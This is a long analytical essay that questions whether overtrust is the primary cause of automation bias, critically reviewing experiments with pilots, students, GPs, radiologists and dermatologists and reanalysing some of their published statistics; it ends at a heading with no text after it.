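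In their abstract, they associate "traditional perspectives" with the view that automation bias comes from overtrust or limited attention, and they present their own review as more nuanced. That makes the review an odd one to cite for the view that overtrust is the primary cause. However, they call trust "a central determinant of overreliance" and, in answer to their question about causes, name trust and task complexity as the predominant factors.

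The strongest figure in the reviews comes from Küper and colleagues' study of 223 dermatologists, in which trust accounted for up to 24.1% of the variance in reliance, a large share for one attitude. Reliance here includes following good advice as well as bad, so the figure doesn't measure how much of the *over*reliance was due to trust. The kind of trust also seems to matter. In Klingbeil and colleagues' trust game, participants who trusted the advice in that situation followed it more, but those with a greater general propensity to trust followed it less.

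These findings are correlations, but two of the 35 studies come closer to testing whether changing people's trust changes their errors. One of them, by Nourani and colleagues, varied whether people first encountered an AI system's strengths or its weaknesses. Those who saw the strengths first relied on it more and made more errors, while those who saw the weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated it. Romeo and Conti class this as anchoring, the undue influence of first impressions. The overtrust explanation also predicts this result, since it holds that people form too high an opinion of a system and then make errors by following it.

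In the other study, Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues gave 92 radiologists positive or negative information about AI before they read mammograms with its help, and found no significant difference between the groups. This result counts against the overtrust explanation, but how strongly depends on whether the information changed how much the radiologists trusted the software, which Romeo and Conti don't report.

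Romeo and Conti conclude that trust alone "does not fully account" for automation bias, because some groups of participants relied on AI too much and others too little. This is a poor reason, because trust would fully account for that pattern if the first groups trusted AI too much and the others trusted it too little.

Romeo and Conti's review contains better reasons to doubt the overtrust explanation. Gaube and colleagues found that radiologists rated advice as lower in quality when they believed an AI had produced it, but relied on it anyway. Cao and colleagues found that people leaned more towards an AI's suggestion when they had less time to decide, and time pressure has no obvious connection with how reliable they thought the AI was. Romeo and Conti also cite Alami and colleagues for the suggestion that people may over-rely on a system to reduce their mental load, even if they don't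 overtrust it.

Romeo and Conti write that miscalibrated trust can result in "overreliance, or over-trust", as if the two words meant the same thing. The most common measure of automation bias in the 35 studies they reviewed was agreement with wrong AI recommendations. If the two words are synonyms, every such agreement counts as overtrust.

The selection of studies may also have affected the result. Romeo and Conti left out research on trust calibration unless it also addressed automation bias, so they may have missed some of the studies that measured overtrust most directly. They acknowledge that their search terms failed to find several relevant papers, and they added others from reference lists and their own files.

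Romeo and Conti's review doesn't establish anything about trust in legal practice. Its abstract names law as one of the fields where automation bias is a critical challenge, but its table of studies lists no judges or lawyers. The studies closest to a court setting are two experiments by Agudo and colleagues, in which 80 and 160 participants assessed a defendant's guilt with an AI's help. Selten and colleagues tested 124 police officers on descriptions of incidents such as burglaries and stabbings, and found no automation bias. The review lists both papers under public administration.

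### How hard it is to check

Jovchevski and colleagues do not cite Lyell and Coiera's 2017 review in the footnote, but they cite it elsewhere for the finding that automation bias also occurs when people have only one task. According to Romeo and Conti's summary, the review's main idea is that errors depend on verification complexity, or how hard it is to check whether the automation is right. A doctor can check a warning about one drug fairly quickly, but to check a system's assessment of how ten drugs interact, she would have to hold much more information in mind, and she may give up.

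Romeo and Conti write that the harder the output is to check, the more likely people are to place undue trust in the system. If so, the difficulty of checking might lead to overtrust, which then leads to the error. But people who find checking too hard might also just accept the output without trusting the system more. In both cases, making the output easier to check should reduce errors, so we could not tell from a reduction which explanation is correct.

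The load explanation has also failed to find support in one study. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017), a simulation with medical students, the researchers varied the complexity of the prescribing tasks and whether participants were interrupted. They expected both to affect errors due to automation bias, but neither did. A complex task may still have an answer that is easy to check, so this result doesn't refute the idea about verification, but it suggests that "complexity" is too loosely defined to predict errors on its own.

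People may also fail to check AI recommendations because they have no incentive to. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used workers from Amazon's crowdwork platform, who had no stake in the task and an interest in finishing quickly. All four that didn't find it used experts on tasks that fitted their jobs. The survey therefore suggests that a lack of incentive may be a large cause of the bias.

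If this is right, we can learn little about trust or professional work from some of the laboratory evidence for automation bias. But experts differ from crowdworkers in knowledge as well as motivation, so comparing the two groups doesn't isolate the effect of incentives. Experts also aren't reliably immune to automation bias on familiar tasks. Romeo and Conti describe a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists read mammograms, and even the very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

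The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a recent summary of the field, does not put trust first. It says people follow incorrect advice because they overlook signs of error or consider the system's judgement superior to their own. It then singles out the human preference for mental shortcuts as a strong predictor of automation bias. Considering the system's judgement superior is close to overtrust, but the other two factors are the attention and shortcut explanations.

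### The law article and the conference paper

Coco (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, asks whether someone who fails to correct a weapon system's mistake can be guilty of a war crime. Coco defines automation bias as "excessive trust in machines' determinations" despite contradictory or different information from other sources. Overtrust is therefore part of the definition, and the article has no experiment or survey that could test whether it causes the bias.

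Coco, drawing on other people's research, writes that people are more prone to automation bias and complacency when they have little to do themselves, when the machine has been reliable, and when they have a heavy workload. The first two could plausibly work by raising trust, but a heavy workload could have its effect without doing so.

Coco's introduction gives an equally ambiguous example of automation bias. In March 2003 a US Patriot missile system mistook a British military aircraft for an Iraqi missile, and its operators shot the aircraft down, killing both crew members. Coco writes that they "chose to trust" the machine, but also that they had about a minute to decide and lacked proper training. Jovchevski and colleagues, discussing Patriot incidents in the same war, add that operators had noticed that some displays were wrong. These operators may still have trusted the system too much,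 or they may have thought it was too dangerous to wait with so little time and a missile apparently on its way.

The conference paper provides even less support for the overtrust explanation. In *On the Influence of Explainable AI on Automation Bias*, Schemmer, Kuehl and colleagues (2022) describe a pre-test for a larger study, an online experiment in which people classified hotel reviews. They asked whether explaining an AI's advice influences automation bias, which they describe as "an over-reliance on AI advice". Explanations are a possible remedy, and a remedy can work without changing trust. The paper is a reasonable source for the link between automation bias and overreliance, but not for the claim that overtrust causes automation bias.

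### Shared citations

Researchers in ergonomics, medicine and law have largely been reading the same works, although the footnote suggests that each field separately came to see overtrust as a primary cause. Coco cites the 2012 article by Goddard and her co-authors, Lyell and Coiera's review, Parasuraman and Manzey's article and the cockpit experiments by Mosier and Skitka's group for the psychology. Romeo and Conti take their account of earlier findings mainly from Goddard's article and Lyell and Coiera's review. Goddard also draws on the cockpit experiments and on Parasuraman and Manzey. Goddard, Coco, and Romeo and Conti are therefore not fully independent support for the explanation, since the last two rely partly on Goddard's article.

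Some of the shared sources don't specifically support the overtrust explanation. Coco writes that experiments showed that pilots tend to "overtrust" automated systems, and cites the 1998 paper by Mosier and colleagues, which defines automation bias as the use of a mental shortcut. Coco also cites the same page of *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* as Jovchevski and colleagues. That page contains the phrase "induced by overtrust", but attention has the central role in that article's own model.

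Later papers also state the claim more firmly. In her thesis, Goddard wrote that miscalibrated trust was "possibly" the strongest factor, and mentioned a predisposition to trust machines only as a possible general trend, with one experiment as an example. Romeo and Conti report that in the 2012 article a predisposition to trust "emerged as the most influential driver". Such a predisposition differs from miscalibrated trust, since someone can be inclined to trust machines in general without overtrusting the one they are using. Jovchevski and colleagues then cite both reviews for the statement that overtrust is "widely recognized as a primary cause".

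The claim could still be true despite the shared citations, and some of the evidence beneath them is separate. Goddard stopped searching in January 2010 and Romeo and Conti included nothing from before 2015, so their reviews have no studies in common. Two separate sets of experiments, mostly with different technology, therefore link trust to reliance. This is good support for the view that trust matters, at least in medicine and in the laboratory. The support doesn't extend to law, because Coco contributes no data and neither Goddard's categories nor Romeo and Conti's table includes legal practice. The footnote's legal source shows what one lawyer has taken from psychology, but not how far judges or officials trust the systems they use.

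## Ergonomics experiments: trust and error measured separately

The cockpit experiments are the oldest evidence these writers share. They show that automation can lead people into errors, but we can't tell from error counts what participants thought of the automation. Other experiments asked participants for their opinion of the system, or tried to change that opinion. In these experiments, trust seems to matter a good deal when evidence that the automation is wrong is in plain view, and less when people have to look for it.

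### The wrong engine

The best-known figures come from the 1992 engine-fire simulation, in which 75% of pilots with an automated checklist shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those with a traditional one. Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, compared two types of electronic checklist with the usual paper one. Degani and Palmer (1991), in *Electronic checklists*, described a test of two electronic checklists and a paper one in a NASA flight simulator. One electronic version required the crew to acknowledge each completed item by hand, while the other automatically marked items as complete. Twelve crews from one airline flew a routine trip of four short legs.

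The two papers have two authors in common and probably report on the same flights. If so, and if the researchers divided the crews equally, only four crews used each checklist, and the famous percentages represent three crews out of four and one out of four. Even if the type of checklist made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in this direction about a quarter of the time. Later experiments with more people found many similar errors, so the effect is probably real, but these percentages are weak evidence of its size.

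In the 1992 paper, some crews also carried out the steps from memory while others worked from a checklist, a comparison that later writers rarely mention. Mosier and colleagues concluded that relying on memory and relying on an automatic checklist are both likely to discourage crews from gathering information. Crews working from memory have no computer to overtrust, but in both conditions crews can complete the procedure without looking at the engine instruments. This fits the shortcut explanation better than the overtrust one.

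The same group's 1998 study tested pilots of "glass cockpits", in which computer screens replace most of the dials. Mosier and colleagues had them fly scenarios with built-in opportunities for omission and commission errors. Making some pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, the more experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors.

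Either learned trust or habit could explain this. A pilot who has flown for thousands of hours with an autopilot that hardly ever fails may stop expecting it to fail. But she also has better evidence than a novice about how often it fails, so her trust should, if anything, be better calibrated. She may instead miss a problem because checking the instruments has become a habit that she carries out without much thought. To distinguish these explanations, one would need to know how often the pilots expected the automation to fail, as well as how many hours they had flown.

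### What the students gained by following the aid

Skitka's experiment with an imperfect monitoring aid did collect such estimates. Half of the 80 students had the aid and half did not, and both groups had to respond to the same 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. The aid stayed silent on six events and gave a wrong directive on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events, while students without it missed 0.18. Skitka concluded that omission errors result from having an aid and not from a general tendency to be inattentive.

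Her averages also show how much the aid helped:

| Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 on which the aid was silent | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which the aid was wrong | 2.1 | about 6 |
| **All 100** | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid gained students about eleven correct responses and lost them about six. Without it, and with a joystick to manage at the same time, they made mistakes in using the instruments and responded correctly to 84 events out of 100. A student who only followed the aid's directives would have scored 88. These scores count against one argument for the overtrust explanation, which holds that any weight the students gave to the aid's directives was too much because the instruments were never wrong.

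So a student who could only do one or the other was better off following the aid than watching the gauges. Using the aid as a prompt and then glancing at the relevant gauge before pressing a button would have been better still. Few students seem to have done this consistently, since their average score was barely higher than they would have got by copying the aid. All of them correctly recalled afterwards that the gauges and other instruments were accurate, so if they overtrusted the aid, it wasn't because they thought it was the more accurate source.

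The results also give some reason to doubt the attention explanation. Steering did not differ significantly between students with and without the aid. If students neglected the gauges because the joystick kept them busy, one might expect the aid to have freed attention for better steering. The two groups also found the tasks equally difficult and reported the same amount of effort. Students with the aid may have just checked less, as a cognitive miser would, without putting the effort into anything else. But extra attention may not improve steering much, in which case the steering comparison is weak evidence against the attention explanation.

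### Belief in the superiority of computers

Jovchevski and colleagues report a more direct test of the overtrust explanation in a footnote. Skitka's group found that believing computers are superior strongly predicted whether people followed wrong directives when the contrary information was easy to see, but only weakly when it was harder to obtain. They concluded that vigilance and effort matter far more in the second case.

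A made-up example shows why the link between trust and error might weaken. A person can follow a wrong directive because she never saw the contrary evidence, or because she saw it and sided with the computer. Suppose that when people see a conflict, 60% of those with a high opinion of computers side with the computer, but only 20% of those with a low opinion do. If the contrary reading is right next to the directive, everybody sees it, and the two groups' error rates are 60% and 20%. Now suppose the reading is several screens away, and 80% of each group never look at it. All of those people follow the directive, as do some of the people who look, so the error rates rise to 92% and 84%.

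| | High opinion of computers | Low opinion of computers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees the contrary reading | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
| 80% of both groups never look | 92% | 84% | 8 points |
| 90% and 50% never look | 96% | 60% | 36 points |

In the second row, belief has the same effect as before on the people who look, but it now hardly predicts errors because so few people look. Overtrust can therefore affect how people weigh evidence even when belief and errors are only weakly linked, but this effect then accounts for few of the errors.

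The third row covers a different version of the overtrust explanation, in which people who think highly of a system also check it less. If that were true, belief in the system should still predict errors well when the evidence is hard to get, because the believers would be the ones who didn't look for it. Skitka's group found only a weak link, which is evidence against this version. Otherwise, overtrust could plausibly be the underlying cause of much apparent laziness and inattention.

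There are two reasons to be careful here. First, the weak and strong correlations come from different experiments, which may have differed in more than how easy the evidence was to see. Second, someone may think that computers usually make better decisions than people but doubt the particular aid she is using, or the reverse. If errors depend on trust in that aid in that setting, a question about computers in general will measure the trust poorly, which tends to weaken the correlation. Poor measurement can't fully explain the weak correlation, though, because beliefs about computers predicted errors well enough when the evidence was visible.

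If Skitka's group is right, overtrust is most likely to be a main cause where reviewers already have the evidence in front of them, such as a pathologist looking at a slide or an official who has read the whole file before seeing a risk score. It is less likely to be the main cause where the evidence is in another database and takes ten minutes to find.

### Knowing why an aid fails

Dzindolet and colleagues' participants expected an automated aid to outperform a human assistant. They had no experience of the aid, so they must have relied on the reputation of such systems. This isn't necessarily overtrust, because the expectation may be correct, as it is when someone expects a calculator to beat a human assistant at long division.

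Participants trusted the aid more after learning why it might err, even though it had made twice as many errors as they had. This finding is harder to explain away, and Jovchevski and colleagues take it to show how easily trust becomes overtrust.

An explanation of an aid's errors can make the aid more useful without making it more accurate. In a hypothetical example, an inspector checks 100 photographs of metal parts for cracks and makes 10 errors. A detection program makes 20 errors on the same photographs. She then learns that the program mistakes shadows for cracks. On the 30 photographs that contain shadows, the program makes 18 errors and she makes three. On the other 70, the program makes two and she makes seven. If she relies on her own judgement for photographs with shadows and on the program for the rest, she will make five errors instead of 10. The program still makes twice as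 many errors as she does overall, but she is right to trust it more than before, at least on photographs without shadows.

Whether Dzindolet's participants overtrusted the aid therefore depends on how they used the explanation. If it helped them recognise the cases where the aid was likely to fail, their trust may have become better calibrated. If they only felt better about the aid and followed it more often in all cases, they were overtrusting it, and would have made more errors because it was wrong so often. A single rating of trust can't distinguish these possibilities. Researchers would have to compare how often participants followed the aid in the cases the explanation covered and in other cases.

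Not everyone can use an explanation as the inspector does. In the more recent studies that Romeo and Conti reviewed, explanations of an AI's output could strengthen misplaced trust if they were too technical or too simple, particularly among less experienced professionals who knew little about AI. To these people, an explanation may mainly make the system seem respectable.

Experiencing failures usually lowers trust instead. Romeo and Conti write that failures, especially the first, can significantly erode it. Skitka's students fit this pattern, since they underestimated the aid after it had failed in 12 of 100 events. But they had also followed about two-thirds of its wrong directives, so a low opinion of an aid evidently doesn't guarantee that people will check it.

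### How much of the error trust accounts for

To judge whether overtrust is a *primary* cause of automation bias, one needs to know how closely trust and errors are related, not just that they are. The usual measure is the correlation coefficient, *r*, which is 0 if there is no straight-line relationship and 1 or −1 if the relationship is perfect. The square of *r* is the share of the variation in one quantity that the other accounts for statistically, so a correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variation.

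If trust and reliance have a correlation of 0.5, and scores follow the usual bell-shaped distribution, a person in the more trusting half of a group has a 67% chance of also being in the half that relies on the system most. If trust had nothing to do with reliance, her chance would be 50%. Guessing which half she falls into from her trust alone would therefore be wrong one time in three, compared with one time in two by chance.

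The figure of up to 24.1% from Küper and colleagues' study of dermatologists corresponds to a correlation of almost exactly this size, but it covers reliance on good advice too. Skitka correlated students' opinions with their errors, which is closer to what the overtrust explanation needs:

| What the student reported after the trials | Correlation with omission errors | Correlation with commission errors | Variation in commission errors accounted for |
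|---|---|---|---|
| The aid helped me respond more accurately | 0.44 | 0.59 | 35% |
| The aid let me off-load responsibility | 0.44 | 0.66 | 44% |
| How often the aid missed an event | −0.32 | −0.28 | 8% |
| How often the aid gave a wrong directive | −0.35 | −0.44 | 19% |

The negative correlations mean that students who considered the aid less reliable made fewer errors. In the text, Skitka concludes the opposite, that students who considered the aid most reliable made the fewest errors. This is probably a slip, because the questions asked how often the aid went wrong, so a high answer indicates a low opinion of it.

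On this reading, all four rows fit the overtrust explanation to some extent. But the strongest correlation is with off-loading responsibility, which isn't a belief about accuracy. A student might leave the gauges to the aid because she thinks it is excellent, or because she thinks her job is to steer and the aid's is to watch the gauges. The weakest correlations are with the questions about how often the aid failed, which come closest to measuring trust against actual reliability.

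Those correlations may not reflect an effect of trust either. A student who regularly checked the gauges would have noticed more of the wrong directives, so she would have followed fewer of them and reported more of them on the questionnaire. Checking would have caused both her low opinion of the aid and her low number of errors. Skitka asked for these estimates only at the end, so her data can't rule this out.

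The estimates are also imprecise, because they come from only 39 students. The correlation between commission errors and the belief that the aid improved accuracy is 0.59, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.34 to 0.76. The belief could therefore account for anything from 11% to 58% of the variation in these errors. If the belief came before the errors, 58% would justify calling trust a primary factor, but 11% would not.

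Some of the variation in how many wrong directives students followed is luck, so other causes need not explain everything that trust doesn't. Each student met only six wrong directives, and a student who tends to follow two in three might follow three of the six on one day and all six on another. The students' scores were widely spread, with 23% following all six directives and about a quarter following two or fewer. Judging from that spread, this kind of luck probably accounts for about a third of the variation. Even a perfect measure of each student's tendency to follow the aid could then account for only about two-thirds.

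Correlations can also miss an effect that everyone shares. If all the students had overtrusted the aid to the same degree and made errors for that reason, trust would not have correlated with errors, even though it caused them. Skitka's students don't seem to have shared such an overestimate, since on average they thought the aid was worse than it was. But in a workplace where every employee has heard the same sales presentation, a survey might show no link between trust and errors even if the presentation caused the errors. To detect a shared effect, researchers have to compare people who were led to trust a system with people who weren't.

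### Advice with an AI label

Klingbeil and colleagues made roughly this comparison in a trust game where some players received advice with an AI label and others did not. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, the game had six rounds, and players kept the same role but faced a stranger in each round. The advice came in the fourth.

Among the players who thought the other side very unlikely to cooperate, the supposed AI's advice raised the cooperation rate from 6% to 44%. If the groups were otherwise alike, the advice changed the decisions of about 38 in every 100 of these players. The effect is large, but even in this group 56% kept to their own judgement.

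Players in this game did not have to search for the contrary evidence. According to Skitka's group, beliefs about computers should matter most under these conditions, and changing a label produced a large difference. The two findings come from very different tasks, more than twenty years apart, and they support each other fairly well. They suggest that overtrust is a serious candidate for explaining strong automation bias, but not that it explains why people fail to look for contrary evidence.

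The experiment's trust ratings complicate this a little, since players followed the advice more if they trusted it in that situation, but less if they were more ready to trust in general. So a general readiness to trust does not explain the AI label's effect. This also conflicts with the view that a predisposition to trust is the most important cause of automation bias. An employer who used a general trust questionnaire to identify staff likely to over-rely on an AI might well pick the wrong people.

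Broad personality measures have not been much better predictors. Skitka gave students two sets of personality scales in each of her three scenario studies. Those who sided with the computer more often were slightly more closed-minded in the airliner study, less tolerant of ambiguity in the car study and fonder of order in the nuclear study. Each correlation was about 0.26, which accounts for 7% of the variation, and none appeared in more than one study. With about ten scales in each study, one would expect one or two such results by chance.

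Trust in a particular system can come from its reputation or its record, but people often can't see the record, because nobody tells them which outputs were right. Romeo and Conti cite work by Lu and Yin suggesting that, in that situation, people who are very confident in their own judgement and know little about how AI works may over-rely on models that agree with them. Suppose a loan officer wrongly regards people with irregular incomes as bad risks, and a scoring system makes the same mistake. Every time they agree, her trust in the system grows. A researcher would find high trust and a series of bad decisions, and might conclude that the trust had caused them, even though the officer would have refused those loans without the system.

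## Experiments with clinicians given wrong advice

After her review, Goddard ran an experiment that recorded both how much doctors trusted a system and how often it misled them. Twenty-six British general practitioners (GPs) each read 20 short patient cases online and chose a prescription for each one. A simulated decision-support system then recommended a prescription, and the GPs could change their answer. The recommendation was right in 364 of the 520 cases (70%) and wrong in the other 156.

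The advice helped overall. The GPs were right 50.4% of the time before they saw it and 58.3% of the time afterwards. They changed 68 wrong answers to right ones and 27 right answers to wrong ones. Those 27 errors were 5.2% of all cases, but this figure understates the risk, because in most cases the GP was already wrong or the advice was right. If the GPs' first answers were right in about half of the 156 cases with wrong advice, as they were overall, they gave up roughly one in three of the right answers that the system contradicted. By the same estimate, they accepted 38% of the corrections they needed, so they were only slightly more likely to follow good advice than bad.

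### Which kind of trust mattered

Goddard asked the GPs how much they trusted decision-support systems in general and, after the last case, how much they trusted this one. General trust made no difference to how often they changed their answers or changed them for the worse. The 18 GPs who trusted this system changed more answers than the eight who distrusted it. They also changed more answers for the worse, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if trust had no effect, and Goddard seems to have counted only differences in the direction she expected. The more usual two-sided test would give about 0.14.

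There were only 27 of these errors, made by 15 GPs, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. The significant result, that doctors who trusted the system more changed more answers, is about reliance, and most of the changes that affected accuracy were improvements. As with Skitka's students, it is also unclear whether trust or reliance came first, because Goddard asked about trust in this system only at the end.

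The four GPs who called the system unreliable are a problem for the overtrust explanation. All four had changed between two and four answers after seeing its advice, and two had made at least one negative consultation, changing a right answer to a wrong one. They may have trusted the system at first and lost faith in it later. If not, those two gave up right answers on the advice of a system they already considered unreliable.

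Mental shortcuts don't explain these errors very well either, since the GPs had already reached an answer and could not reread the case once the advice appeared. Self-doubt is a more likely explanation, as their average confidence on a six-point scale was 3.76 before decisions they went on to change and 4.5 before those they kept. Goddard also tested whether high trust and low confidence together produced more changes than either would alone, and found no sign of it. However, she had only one trust rating per doctor and had to compare it with the doctor's average confidence, which hides the difference between easy and hard cases. She suggests that asking about trust in every case would have been better.

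More trust would have improved the group's results. If the GPs had copied every recommendation, they would have got 70% of the prescriptions right, about 12 percentage points more than they did.

### Alerts that students could check

In Lyell and colleagues' prescribing experiment, 120 medical students could check the system's output, and the researchers told them to do so. Each student prescribed for nine imaginary patients, and each patient's list of medicines included one that was unsafe for them. For three patients, the system flagged the unsafe medicine. For another three, it missed the unsafe medicine and flagged a safe one. For the remaining three, it gave no alerts.

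| | Missed the unsafe medicine | Withheld a safe medicine |
|---|---|---|
| No alerts | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct alerts | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong alerts | 77.8% | 64.3% |

The system's false alarms caused a larger share of the students' errors than its missed alerts did. Students missed the unsafe medicine in 78% of the scenarios where the system failed to flag it, but they also missed it in 49% of the scenarios without the system, so most of these misses would have happened anyway. They rarely withheld a safe medicine without a false alarm, so the alarm accounts for nearly nine in ten of these commission errors.

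Lyell and colleagues had told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always double-check them in a built-in drug reference and follow the reference if the two disagreed. One detail of the design suggests that most of the students who obeyed the false alarms did look something up. In some scenarios, the researchers interrupted students with a dose calculation, which appeared only while they were viewing drug information. In the scenario with wrong alerts, 116 of the 120 students triggered it, and 69 of those 116 still withheld the safe medicine.

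Some of them may have looked up a different medicine, or read the right entry without taking it in. Lyell and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which people made commission errors after viewing all the information they needed, which researchers call "looking but not seeing". Another possible cause is caution. A student who suspects that an alert is false may still leave the medicine out, because giving a harmful drug seems worse than withholding a useful one. That student doesn't overtrust the alert, but she writes the same prescription as a student who does.

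### Ten right suggestions in a row

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists with different amounts of experience to assign 50 mammograms to categories on BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting the categories, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. These details come from *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning.

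| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Diagnostic Imaging notes that Dratsch and colleagues did not compare these results with how radiologists perform without AI, so we can't tell how much of the 60-point gap for inexperienced radiologists is harm from wrong suggestions. If they would have got 50% right on their own, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 30 points and right ones raised it by about 30. If they would have got 75% right, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 55 points.

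The researchers included the ten opening cases to make the system credible and so build learned trust. Suppose a radiologist starts with no opinion of the system and recognises that its first ten suggestions are right. She could use a standard rule (add one to the successes and two to the trials) to estimate that the next suggestion has an 11 in 12, or 92%, chance of being right. The system was right on 70% of the remaining 40 mammograms, so she would overtrust it by 22 percentage points, even though her estimate was reasonable given its record. If overtrust caused the errors in this experiment, the researchers had largely created it through their choice of opening cases.

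The design can't show that it did, though, because every radiologist saw the same run of right suggestions. Dratsch and colleagues would have needed a second group that saw some wrong suggestions at the start. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging*, a review of AI in diagnosing Alzheimer's disease, describes a similar experiment in which researchers varied whether physicians saw correct or incorrect diagnostic suggestions first. The order did not affect how readily the physicians accepted later suggestions. That is some evidence against learned trust as the main cause, at least over a short session.

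In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave each of 59 nurses and nine physicians 21 short cases, all with a diagnosis and recommendation written by a language model. For each case, participants accepted or rejected the recommendation, rated their trust in it, and then learned whether it was right. The first four recommendations were right and the next two were wrong.

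In one of the two sets of cases, average trust rose from 5.04 to 5.38 out of 7 over the first four recommendations, which were all correct, then fell to 3.56 at the fifth, which was wrong. Participants gave the fifth rating before learning of the error, so they evidently noticed a problem themselves. Even so, 28 of the 68 accepted the recommendation. Over the whole experiment, participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations, although they learned the right answer after every case and the system was wrong more often than right. The system's early accuracy therefore can't fully explain why they kept accepting wrong advice.

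### Following advice they doubted

Choudhury and colleagues' participants trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones, by about 0.8 points on the seven-point scale. They also accepted about 84% of the right recommendations but only 50% of the wrong ones, so they could tell good advice from bad to some extent. Many participants still accepted wrong recommendations, although the group trusted these less on average. It is less certain whether individuals accepted recommendations they themselves doubted, because Choudhury and colleagues did not test how each person's trust related to their decision.

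Their measure would have made such a test difficult anyway. It averaged participants' ratings of how much they trusted the recommendation, how transparent it seemed, and how likely they were to act on it, which is closer to reliance than to trust. Participants also answered the trust questions after the accept-or-reject question on the same screen, so some may have adjusted their ratings to match their decision. The participants came from a paid online panel, and their status as nurses or physicians was self-reported.

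Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, came closer to separating opinion from error. They showed 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine eight chest X-rays with diagnostic advice. Human experts had written all the advice, which was deliberately wrong for two of the X-rays. The researchers told randomly chosen participants that the advice came from an AI and told the rest that it came from an experienced radiologist.

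Romeo and Conti note that radiologists rated the advice lower when it had the AI label, but wrong advice misled them about as much with either label. If errors depended on how highly people rate a machine, the radiologists should have made fewer errors when the wrong advice was labelled as AI, but Gaube and colleagues found no clear sign of this. The experiment provides some of the strongest evidence against the view that clinicians make these errors because they think especially highly of computers. They may still trust advice too much, whoever gives it.

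Gaube and colleagues suggest that the difference in ratings may have been too small to affect diagnoses, or that radiologists may not have reported their real attitudes. The label could also have had a moderate effect that the experiment was too small to detect. Radiologists' low opinion of AI may not be typical. In a later experiment, reported in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, physicians rated AI advice more highly than human advice, though all of the advice was correct.

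Gaube and colleagues also classified participants by how they responded to wrong advice. About 28% of the radiologists were "susceptible", meaning that they gave a wrong diagnosis every time the advice was wrong, and another 28% were never misled. However, each participant saw only two pieces of wrong advice. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of being wrong each time, we would expect 25% to be wrong twice and 25% to be right twice, which is close to the observed split. Stable differences between radiologists, including differences in how much they trust advice, therefore seem to explain rather little of who made the errors. This comparison would not reveal overtrust if all the radiologists shared it to a similar degree.

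Clinicians often seem uneasy when they follow bad advice. The physicians Gaube and colleagues studied were less confident in wrong diagnoses than in right ones. *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a pilot study in which GPs assessed skin lesions with a fictitious AI, reports that the AI made them more confident in straightforward cases, but not when its output was wrong. A doctor who fully believed a wrong diagnosis would presumably find it reassuring.

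### A figure that is probably four times too large

The best-known estimate of how much trust matters comes from dermatology. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) asked 223 dermatologists to rate 24 skin lesions on a scale from definitely benign to definitely malignant. The dermatologists then saw an AI's rating and could revise their own. The researchers truthfully told them that the AI was 80% accurate (it misclassified five of the 24 lesions).

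The figure that Küper and colleagues published for the share of variance in reliance explained by trust, up to 24.1%, is almost certainly a mistake. In a regression with one predictor, the share of variance explained, R², can be worked out from the test statistic F and the residual degrees of freedom:

R² = F ÷ (F + degrees of freedom)

Küper and colleagues seem to have reported the correlation, R, as if it were R² in their 24.1% result. They give F = 13.9 with 222 degrees of freedom, so R² is 13.9 ÷ (13.9 + 222), or 5.9%, and the square root of 0.059 is about 0.24. In the same paragraph, they give a nearly identical F of 13.6 for another measure of reliance and correctly state that trust explained 5.8% of it.

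The correlation between trust and reliance is therefore about 0.24, not the 0.5 that the published figure implies. A dermatologist in the more trusting half of the group has about a 58% chance, not 67%, of being in the half that relies most on the AI.

The 24.1% figure concerns how often dermatologists corrected a wrong first answer after good advice. The relevant measure for automation bias is instead how often they kept a right answer when the AI contradicted it. Küper and colleagues report that trust explained 21% of the variance in this measure, but here too the F-statistic (10.2) implies a much lower figure, about 4%. More trusting dermatologists did give up more right answers, but trust only weakly predicted who would do so.

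The study's design probably explains part of this link's weakness. On average, the AI contradicted only two or three of each dermatologist's right answers, so luck must account for even more of the variation than it did among Skitka's students. Küper and colleagues also asked about trust only after the task, so, as with Goddard's results, it is unclear which came first.

These dermatologists mostly had the opposite problem. They abandoned 82 of the 569 right answers the AI contradicted (14%), but kept 1,245 of the 1,384 wrong answers it could have corrected (90%). Their accuracy rose only from 64% to 65%, even though they knew the AI was 80% accurate.

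Dermatologists who more readily trusted technology in general also trusted this AI more, and so relied on it more. Goddard found no such effect of general trust, and in Klingbeil and colleagues' trust game the relationship was reversed. The evidence that a trusting disposition leads to automation bias is therefore inconsistent. In all three experiments, however, people who trusted the particular system or its advice relied on it more.

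### Experience and skill

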